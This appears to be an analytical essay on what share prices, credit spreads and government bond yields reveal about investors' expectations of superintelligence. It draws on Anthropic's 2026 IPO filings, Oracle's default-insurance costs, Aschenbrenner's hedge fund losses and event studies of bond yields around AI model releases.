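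The short-term contracts support Altman's argument that having too little compute is expensive. Anthropic hadn't reserved enough capacity in advance and paid extra to get it quickly. The accounts don't show whether it needed the capacity for customers or for research. If Dylan Patel is right that more of its new compute was going to research, some of the $5.0 billion was an investment in future models.

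Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). By the end of September, the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, mostly for the same reason.

Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accountants count that increase as a loss. If an investor pays $1 million for notes that convert into shares now worth $10 million, the company reports a $9 million loss without paying anyone. The exchange does hurt other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, but the reported loss doesn't measure Anthropic's ability to pay its bills.

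Anthropic's cash is a better guide to its finances. Mowshowitz reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in 2026.

### $895 billion of commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely. Anthropic left its own total blank, so readers added up the contracts. Press reports on an earlier leaked draft gave $518 billion. After the October filing, 虎嗅网 counted more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The lower figures probably leave out some longer contracts, leases that hadn't started and deals signed after the accounts closed in June.

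On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the figure it had earlier left blank, reporting about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. The total included deals signed after the end of September, and nearly all of it was for compute and infrastructure. Part of the increase was new spending, since Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud had risen from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion.

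The amount Anthropic promised is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was about 70 times the $20 billion annual revenue rate it expected to reach at the end of 2025, so Anthropic's promise, though large, seems much easier to keep.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 160% in 2025. If it spread the $895 billion evenly over ten years and kept compute at 48% of revenue, it would need annual revenue of about $187 billion, almost three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Over twenty years, the period Rijo gives, it would need about $93 billion a year. Ordinary sales could plausibly reach either figure, so Anthropic could meet its commitments without superintelligence if its customers keep buying. However, the payments won't be spread evenly, and competition could cut its prices.

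According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees. Together with the cash Anthropic already had, this would cover about a fifth of its spending commitments.

The commitments also affect how investors should interpret the cloud companies' order backlogs. Anthropic's contracts are worth about $121 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft. If each company counts its contract in full, Anthropic accounts for about a fifth of the backlogs at Alphabet and AWS, and about 7% of Microsoft's. A good part of what looks like ordinary demand therefore comes from commitments by a company that expects its own research to accelerate.

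### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which develops its own AI models as well as rockets, sold shares to the public in June 2026, before Anthropic did. It also rents compute to Anthropic, which has reportedly agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI. That is about $15 billion a year, enough for 375 to 600 megawatts at the $25 to $40 million a megawatt that Dylan Patel says SpaceX has charged its compute customers.

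For SpaceX's shareholders, this contract is an ordinary sale. As with other leases, the tenant would keep any gains from automated research. But SpaceX also loses that computing capacity to a direct competitor for what may be the most important years.

OpenAI's prospectus wasn't public as of late October. According to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, OpenAI had filed a confidential draft by June, and people expected it to list in 2027. So Altman and Pachocki haven't yet had to publish their plans for an automated researcher alongside audited accounts, or explain to investors how much of OpenAI's compute the researcher needs.

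### From speeches to legal text

Claims about the present changed least in Anthropic's prospectus. The company says that AI does a growing share of its research and that this has already made the research faster, much as Favaro and Clark wrote in June. The prospectus also keeps the large promises about medicine, but states them as opinions. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage that begins "we believe" and says AI will "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. Ellison did not use such qualifiers at the White House.

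The claim that AI will build its own successors changed the most between the investor video and the risk factors. Anthropic presented it in the video as a source of accelerating gains that rivals would struggle to match, but warned in the risk factors that it could outpace the company's safety work and that the company might not notice in time. A shareholder who paid extra for recursive self-improvement would have little to sue over if it never happened, because Anthropic had described it as uncertain and dangerous and had said it wouldn't let Claude build its successors alone.

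## How shareholders and lenders priced the promise

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, nine days after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. They closed at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) Investors lose money when they are wrong, so the prices they pay are better evidence of their beliefs than what they say at conferences, though many different beliefs can produce the same price.

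*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same close, but the higher one looks right. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. At the closing price of $97.17, those shares were worth $1.75 trillion. A value of $1.3 trillion would imply a price of about $72, which is inside the range Anthropic had proposed earlier in the month, so that figure may be out of date or may leave out some shares.

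### Working backwards from the price

An investor who wants a return of 10% a year for ten years needs the investment to grow to about 2.6 times its starting value. If Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no new shares, it would therefore have to be worth about $4.5 trillion in late 2036. At $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, a fairly normal price for a big technology company, Anthropic would need to earn about $182 billion a year. Alphabet's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $105 billion a year, and Anthropic made an operating loss.

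The answer depends a lot on the assumptions, as the table shows. Investors usually want a return of more than 10% from a risky company and pay less than 25 times profit for one that has stopped growing.

| Yearly return the investor wants | Value needed in 2036 | Yearly profit needed, at 25 times profit | At 15 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.8tn | $151bn | $252bn |
| 10% | $4.5tn | $182bn | $303bn |
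| 15% | $7.1tn | $283bn | $472bn |

Anthropic will also almost certainly issue more shares, to pay staff and perhaps help cover its $895 billion of commitments. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the $182 billion becomes about $221 billion.

### Does $182 billion a year need superintelligence?

The price investors paid for Anthropic probably didn't depend on superintelligence. The company's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so investors were paying about 26 times sales. If Anthropic eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $607 billion to justify that price, which means growing 24% a year for ten years. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year.

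Charging employers $100 a month for each of half a billion office workers would bring in about $600 billion a year. At that price, Volkswagen's 330,000 Copilot users would be worth $400 million a year, and Anthropic would need some 1,500 customers of that size to reach the total. Such an enormous software business might well require AI that can do much of an office job, but it wouldn't require AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything or that designs its own successors.

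Some buyers may have been paying for superintelligence. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that Anthropic becomes a successful software company worth $1 trillion today, and a 10% chance that it reaches superintelligence first and is worth $8.5 trillion. On average, the company would be worth $1.75 trillion to them. A buyer who gives superintelligence no chance but is more optimistic about office software could pay the same price.

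Anthropic's price puts a rough upper limit on how likely investors think the most extreme payoff is. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year. If superintelligence brought Anthropic a profit equal to 2% of that by 2036, the company would be worth at least $55 trillion then, or about $21 trillion today at a 10% return. Even if its ordinary business were worth nothing, a price of $1.75 trillion would imply no more than about an 8% chance of that outcome. Investors may doubt that superintelligence is coming so soon, or that rivals and governments would let Anthropic keep the money.

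A first-day price is also a noisy measure. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its value rose by half a trillion dollars by noon and lost half of that gain by the close, though investors had learned little about AI in those hours. The offering included only about 5% of the company's shares, and Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). On the same day, worries about AI's prospects pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows.

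### Two tests for an "AGI-pilled" market

The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives suggested a different approach, comparing companies with each other. Its *How would we know if market were "AGI" pilled?*, written after Meta's October 2025 results, proposes two signs that investors have come to believe in AGI. ("AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming.) The first is Alphabet becoming the world's most valuable company, because it makes its own chips, trains its own models and owns part of Anthropic. The second is OpenAI or Anthropic going public and staying more valuable than an established giant such as Meta, which would suggest that investors think building the best model is the best business, whatever it earns in the near term.

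Alphabet hadn't passed the first test on the day of Anthropic's listing, when ABC News ranked Apple first at $5.1 trillion, followed by Microsoft at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia at $3.6 trillion. Apple isn't one of the four big spenders on data centers, so its lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors expect owners of AI computers to capture most of the value. The newsletter also argues that a seller of "picks and shovels" such as Nvidia shouldn't be the largest company if investors believe in AGI, since one or two successful developers would eventually make their own tools. Nvidia is no longer the largest, but no AI developer has taken its place.

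It is too early to apply the second test, which requires a *persistent* lead, because Anthropic has traded for about two weeks. Neither test separates superintelligence from ordinary success very well. The newsletter acknowledges this about Alphabet, which was already the world's most profitable company. It is also true of Anthropic, whose sales have grown so fast that it could overtake Meta simply as a software company. The newsletter's author had also recently bought more Alphabet shares.

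### When companies raised their spending plans

Share price movements after companies announced plans to build more data centers are a more direct test. Shareholders should have welcomed bigger budgets if they thought that whoever owned the most computers would win the race to superintelligence, but their reactions were mixed.

Meta's shares fell about 11% after the October 2025 call on which Zuckerberg said Meta would have the computers ready if superintelligence came early. Alphabet raised its spending forecast the same evening, and its shares rose by 2% or 3%. A day later Amazon also raised its spending, reported faster growth at AWS, and gained almost 10%. Alphabet and Amazon could justify their spending by citing cloud customers, while Meta relied mostly on an argument about the future. But Meta also reported a large one-off tax charge that evening, so the drop can't be attributed entirely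 to the superintelligence argument.

In January 2026 Meta forecast a far larger increase in spending, and this time its shares rose about 10%, because it also expected its advertising revenue to grow quickly. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% on the same day, after it disclosed that around 45% of its order backlog came from OpenAI. Shareholders did not always reward companies with cloud customers. Amazon's shares fell about 6% in February when it forecast $200 billion of spending, even though AWS was growing faster than before.

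Oracle's share price shows the change in shareholders' mood most clearly. The shares jumped 36% in a day in September 2025, when Oracle announced a huge increase in orders, most of it from OpenAI, along with its spending forecast for the year. They fell about 11% in December, when Oracle raised that forecast by $15 billion. OpenAI was still the main customer, but shareholders had started to ask whether it could pay and how Oracle would raise the money in the meantime.

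By October 2026, one company's plans could hurt the shares of others. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) reports that when Meta said it would issue new shares to pay for more expansion, worry about excessive spending sent shares of SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave down sharply. Both companies rent out AI computers, so a big buyer's plan to expand might have been good news for them, but investors seem to have worried more that even Meta now needed outside money.

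These reactions suggest that shareholders mostly judged the spending by current sales and by how companies would pay for it. But the reactions can't be attributed to the spending plans alone, because companies announce them together with their profits and forecasts.

### What lenders charged Oracle

Lenders see the bet differently because the most they can get is their money back with interest. Suppose a company has a 10% chance that its shares rise tenfold within a year, a 60% chance that they stay flat, and a 30% chance that it goes bankrupt. On average, $100 of its shares would be worth $160 after a year. But $100 lent to it at 8.5% would return about $88 on average if lenders recovered 40% in a bankruptcy. An investor who believed these odds would have reason to buy the shares but not to lend. Debt prices therefore show how likely investors think failure is, without the effect of hopes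 for a huge payoff.

Credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt, give the clearest of these prices. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. On 4 December 2026, five-year insurance on Oracle's debt cost a record 384.87 basis points, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report, so protecting $10 million of Oracle bonds cost about $385,000 a year.

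The yearly chance of default is roughly the premium divided by the share of the money a lender would lose. The table assumes, as traders usually do, that lenders lose 60%.

| Date | Yearly premium | Implied chance of default each year | Over five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | under 0.6% | under 1% | under 5% | Dubitsky |
| 20 July 2026 | 2.03% | 3.4% | 16% | 财联社 |
| 12 November 2026 | about 3% | 5% | 23% | Dubitsky |
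| 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | 6.4% | 28% | BriefTea |

The true chances of default are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for a risk that would hit them when other AI investments were failing too. Some buyers also use insurance on Oracle's debt as a convenient hedge against trouble anywhere in AI. *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese report on the July record, calls Oracle the American credit market's main gauge of AI risk. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) describes investors buying protection against a CoreWeave default as well.

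Most of Oracle's trouble comes from OpenAI, which accounts for nearly half of its order book. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one notch above junk, the grade for companies with a substantial risk of default. The December record followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day, and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47%.

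Dubitsky thinks Oracle's rating should be six notches lower still, but he has been predicting its downfall since December 2025. In July, a Morgan Stanley analyst said Oracle wasn't about to fall to junk, partly because it could still raise money by selling shares. Dubitsky also reports that an $18 billion loan for the New Mexico data center was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. The site has had trouble getting power, so the discount may reflect construction delays as much as doubts about OpenAI.

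These prices partly reflect what lenders expect from superintelligence. If they were confident that OpenAI would automate AI research by its target of March 2028 and grow rich from it, they would expect it to pay Oracle, and Oracle's debt would look safe. Evidently they aren't confident of that, or they don't expect the profits to arrive before the bills are due.

### From cash to borrowed money

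Lenders' opinions matter more than they used to because the big companies no longer pay for everything themselves. A company's choice between debt and stock to raise the rest is a small clue to what its managers believe. New shareholders get a share of every future gain, while lenders get a fixed return, so managers who were sure that superintelligence would multiply their company's value should borrow as much as they safely could and avoid selling shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet borrowed more than twice as much as it raised from stock, but it still sold $12.4 billion of stock, and Meta planned to sell some too. Both companies may simply have wanted to keep their debts low, which would be sensible if they weren't sure when the data centers would pay off.

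Anthropic had less choice, because a company with its history of losses can't borrow cheaply on the scale it needs. It raised roughly $81 billion in its offering, the largest on record.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

A few investors bet on the forecast directly. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays, *Situational Awareness*, set out the full argument for building data centers. He opened a hedge fund of the same name in July 2024 with a reported $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

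The fund invested in companies that would supply the data centers. Faber (2026) reports in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that the fund's largest holdings in March 2026 included the memory makers Sandisk and Micron and the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave. It also bet against software companies such as Adobe, presumably because it expected AI to take their business.

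The fund's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission also listed options that would pay out if AI chip stocks fell, covering $8.46 billion of shares, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). That was more than half of the $13.68 billion the fund disclosed, though the options would have cost far less than the shares they covered. They may have been insurance, or a bet that memory and cloud companies would do better than chip designers. Either way, even a believer as famous as Aschenbrenner wasn't simply buying everything connected to AI.

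The strategy did extremely well for two years. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 1,000% for the fund's gains, while Noqta gives about 439% after costs. Son says the fund reached $45 billion, but others say it reached a little over $20 billion. Even an elevenfold gain would have turned the original $225 million into only about $2.5 billion, so most of the fund's growth must have come from money that arrived later.

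The fund had also borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). An investor with $1 who borrows $3 can buy $4 of shares, and a 25% fall wipes out the original dollar. In July 2026 the four holdings above each fell more than 35%, while the software companies the fund had bet against rose. Banks demanded their money, and the fund sold its public shares at a discount to the investment firm Citadel. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) compares the episode to the collapse of Archegos, another heavily indebted fund, a few years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission later sent banks subpoenas about the fund's trading, according to Fortune (2026), though a subpoena doesn't mean the agency suspects anyone of wrongdoing.

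The fund had about $10 billion left, mostly in private companies. By November, Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with new borrowing, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund had grown from eight employees to about thirty and was looking for a chief risk officer. It had also resumed buying public shares, and at the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. SharonAI fell 58% in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned the shares when they fell.

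This shows how badly an investor can do by betting on a distant event with money that banks can recall at short notice. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast, which was about AI in 2027 and later. The investment that lasted was a stake in Anthropic, recently worth an estimated $5 billion. That fits the argument that developers will capture more of the value than their suppliers, but the stake also survived because private shares have no daily price to trigger a bank's demand for cash.

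### The September call for a slowdown

In an essay published on Saturday 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked developers to slow their work on more capable models so that safety research could keep up. Altman and Musk backed the proposal, though Altman said that "pacing" didn't mean stopping. Investors had a reason to reconsider what they would pay for fast progress, because a slowdown would delay automated research and superintelligence but would not affect most of the revenue from existing models. The table shows what happened when markets opened on Monday.

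| Share or index | Change on 14 September | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Choe |
| SK Hynix | more than −6% | Sunil |
| PHLX index of chip companies | −5.9% | Scott |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Choe |
| SpaceX | −2% | Choe |
| S&P 500 index of large American companies | −0.5% | Choe |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.8% | Xinhua |
| Adobe | +5.3% | Choe |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | Choe |

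The chip index had its worst day since July, according to *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026). *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that European chip companies such as ASML and Infineon also fell sharply in early trading. But more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), and the gainers included software companies that had dropped earlier on fears of competition from AI. Investors seemed to believe that slower progress would hurt the sellers of AI equipment and help the businesses that AI threatened.

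Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports a more surprising 2.8% rise in communication services. Alphabet and Meta dominate that group, so it could hardly have gained that much without at least one of them rising. If their shareholders had been counting on superintelligence, a delay should have lowered the share prices. The reaction makes more sense if they saw the spending as a race that no company could leave on its own, because an agreement to slow down would then let both companies keep more of their cash. Amazon, which spends even more, fell slightly.

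Several other things happened that weekend and that Monday. In an interview published on Saturday, Altman had said that OpenAI would probably delay its own listing until 2027, which was bad for SoftBank regardless of AI progress. Oil was above $105 a barrel because of the war in Iran. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. But expensive oil and higher interest rates should have hurt most companies, so they don't easily explain why chip makers fell while software companies rose.

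It is harder to estimate how much of the chip makers' value rested on fast progress, because the answer depends on how seriously investors took the call. If it raised the chance of a real slowdown by ten percentage points, Nvidia's 3.4% fall implies that a slowdown would cut its value by about a third. If it raised the chance by fifty points, the implied loss is only about 7%. Investors had good reason to be sceptical, since President Trump rejected the idea of new limits almost at once. Even a loss of a third wouldn't all reflect a bet on superintelligence, because developers that trained new models more slowly would also buy fewer chips for ordinary use.

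The same pattern had appeared in July, when shares in AI suppliers fell and shares in software companies rose without any call for a slowdown. Investors were worried about whether the spending would pay off, partly because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released a new model, Kimi K3. Some of September's fall may have reflected the same worry, triggered by Amodei's essay.

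## What government bond yields say about investors' beliefs

The value of shares and company debt depends on which companies succeed. A US government bond pays the same regardless, so its yield (the yearly return to someone who buys it today) is a better guide to what investors expect for the whole economy. In theory, yields on long-term government bonds should be high if investors think superintelligence is near. They rose a lot in 2026, but large government deficits could also explain the rise. Long-term yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

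### Why superintelligence should raise interest rates

People save in order to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If enough people think this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more interest. The effect is on the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. A standard approximation is

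r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + h

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later.
- γ is aversion to uneven consumption. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- σ² is the variance of that growth, a measure of uncertainty. It lowers the rate because people save more when they fear bad years.
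- h is the yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and uncertainty and extinction risk are negligible. If people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, the real rate is 11%, which is 8 percentage points higher. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add another percentage point.

A long-term yield rises far less when the boom is only possible than when it is certain. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today at a real rate of 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 10% after five years, the bond would be worth about $50. If the boom has a 10% chance of happening, the bond is worth the probability-weighted average of those two prices, or about $72, which raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point.

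There is also a limit to how much the prospect of superintelligence can raise yields. Even if the bond became worthless to its owner, because everyone was dead or had all they could want, a 10% chance of that would lower its price by only 10%. Spread over thirty years, this adds 0.35 percentage points to the yield. The table shows how much different probabilities would add.

| Chance of the boom | 10-year yield, if growth is 10% from year 5 | 10-year ceiling | 30-year yield, if growth is 10% from year 15 | 30-year ceiling |
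|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.3 points | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 25% | +0.9 | +2.9 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 50% | +1.8 | +6.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |

The ceiling also applies to extinction. If investors shared Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and expected any extinction to come within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would be only 0.4 to 1 percentage point higher.

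### Low rates as a forecast

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, January 2023) used this reasoning to argue that markets didn't expect transformative AI for at least thirty years. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. The paper defined transformative AI as AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's, and its main example was growth of 30% a year. If γ is 1 and there is no uncertainty, that growth implies a real interest rate of 31%. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it had averaged 0.7% over the year. Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a real yield of minus 2.4%.

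They saw two possible explanations. Either transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. Someone who expected transformative AI sooner might still hesitate to make that bet, because it could take many years to pay off, and Aschenbrenner's fund lost most of its money on a much shorter one.

They chose bonds over shares because share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even a boom could lower their prices by raising interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today.

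The argument depends on evidence that real rates follow expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next ten to twenty years tended to be faster. In professional forecasts from 89 countries, real rates also rose when forecasters expected more growth. But inflation-linked bonds are fairly new. The American data began in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two separate decades, and growth was nowhere near 10% in either.

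They also describe two cases in which a boom wouldn't raise rates. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbors, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. They also have no reason to save less if AI creates new goods worth saving for, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Neither case affects the argument about extinction. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection to the growth argument, that "economic growth" isn't a single thing.

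So low yields in 2022 were good evidence that investors weren't confident of transformative AI. They were much weaker evidence against investors seeing a 10% chance of it, because that belief might have raised yields only slightly.

### What yields did when developers released models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi therefore looked at how yields changed around the release of new models, a method called an event study. They measured yields before and after each release and averaged the changes, so that unrelated news should mostly cancel out. They published a first version as Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, and a July 2026 revision under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

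| | July 2025 version | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 15, from 2023 and 2024 | 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Trading days before and after each release | 15 | 15 and 30 |
| Average fall in Treasury yields | more than 0.12 points | more than 0.10 points at some maturities |
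| Implied fall in expected yearly growth per release, if γ is 2 | 0.066 points | 0.049 points |
| Or implied fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome | 0.132 points | 0.098 points |

Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. In the revision, the decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release and lasted for weeks. The early start makes some sense because outside testers had access to some models before the public did.

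The revision also handles overlapping releases better. By 2025 developers were releasing models so often that the weeks after one release overlapped with the weeks before the next. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases around it.

They then checked whether chance could explain the falls. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often the fake dates gave a result as extreme as the real ones. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.13 for the 30-day window. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

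A permutation test could be misleading if developers time their releases in response to each other. So Andrews and Farboodi also kept the real dates and shifted the yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15. These four results are suggestive but not strong.

The evidence is stronger when they separate good news about AI progress from bad. They checked whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, had moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17, for which the permutation test gave p-values of 0.007 and 0.040, and did not change significantly around the other 13. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount, but only in the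 shorter window.

The pattern held when they left out any single release, though it lost statistical significance without certain pairs or trios of releases. One worrying date is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier. The pattern also held at long maturities after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

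### Why the falls are a puzzle

Good news about AI should raise yields whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Under the formula, yields fall only if expected growth falls, uncertainty rises, or investors put less weight on extreme outcomes.

Investors may have expected lower growth, since some economists think that widespread use of AI could slow the economy. But the size of the drop is hard to believe, because expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points over the 30 releases, more than half of a normal growth rate.

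The drop in the probability of extreme outcomes, which include both extinction and such abundance that nobody needs savings, is just as hard to believe. The yearly probability would have to fall by 2.9 percentage points over the 30 releases, so investors must have started with at least 2.9% unless other news had raised it in between. But the thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so the rest of the formula would have to add up to less than minus 1%.

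Andrews and Farboodi give another reason why extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative prices. Yet ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, most likely because investors expected less inflation.

Greater uncertainty fits better with a faster route to powerful AI, which could make the future both richer and riskier. But uncertainty about AI's effect on long-run growth should lower yields more at more distant dates. Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of this pattern and concluded that such uncertainty played little role, at least in their simplified model. In the 2025 version of their paper, they had suggested that the releases made investors more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. In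 the revision, they say the question can't be settled with the data.

The formula also treats everyone as one person who shares in all the gains, which may be its main problem. If AI makes shareholders rich while office workers fear for their wages, the workers save more and buy safe bonds, so yields fall even though the economy is growing faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

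Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection. They argued that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of wealthy people, so if an elite expected to become extremely rich, its members would save less and push rates up. That answer works only if the same people also set the price of safe bonds. Predictions about interest rates depend heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier model from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people who are already rich end up controlling more of the AI labor, and the expectation of this raises interest rates well before the AI arrives.

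Yields could fall on good news for two other reasons. Wealthy households may save most of their AI gains and put some of the money in government bonds, or faster growth may bring in more tax and make the government a safer borrower. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the second explanation, because the cost of insuring US government debt showed no clear pattern around the releases.

Nvidia's share price showed no lasting reaction to the model releases either, which is difficult to explain if they were major news about AI. Investors may have already expected the models, but then it is unclear why bond yields moved.

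### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the Andrews and Farboodi study were closed, meaning that the developer does not release the weights (the numbers that determine how the model works). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Its sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including Meta's Llama and several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

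Thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend fifteen trading days after the release of a closed AI model, and 0.11 to 0.15 points above trend after the release of an open one. The difference between the two groups is statistically strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

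This difference is a serious problem for the idea that yields respond to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Björkegren checked whether the difference came from the models' capabilities, how far they were behind the best model, or whether an open model was Chinese, but none of these explained it. A shift in the Metaculus forecast, which mattered so much in the other study, did not explain it either.

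Openness itself could matter to investors. If anyone can download a good model, many companies may borrow money to adapt it and buy computers to run it, which would push rates up. If only a few rich developers have the best models, they can pay for more of the investment themselves. But Björkegren's data can't distinguish this from other explanations, including coincidental timing.

### How much thirty releases can show

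The result could more easily be a coincidence than the number of releases suggests, because the windows around the releases overlap. Each window covers 61 trading days, 30 on each side of the release, so the 30 windows total 1,830 days. The whole period had only about 800 trading days, so an average day falls inside more than two windows. The regression can separate the effects only by assuming that they add up and that every release in a group moves yields in the same way, which is a big assumption when the list includes both GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

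Other news also moves yields by as much as an average release does. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points on 15 October 2026, after an AI scare made investors worry about growth. Two worse-than-expected inflation reports around the same time would normally have pushed yields up.

In November the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.91% in a week, according to figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Anthropic said that same week that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and the yield moved in the direction the formula predicts. But it was also the week after the midterm elections, and a single case is not enough to separate the causes.

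### Yields in late 2026

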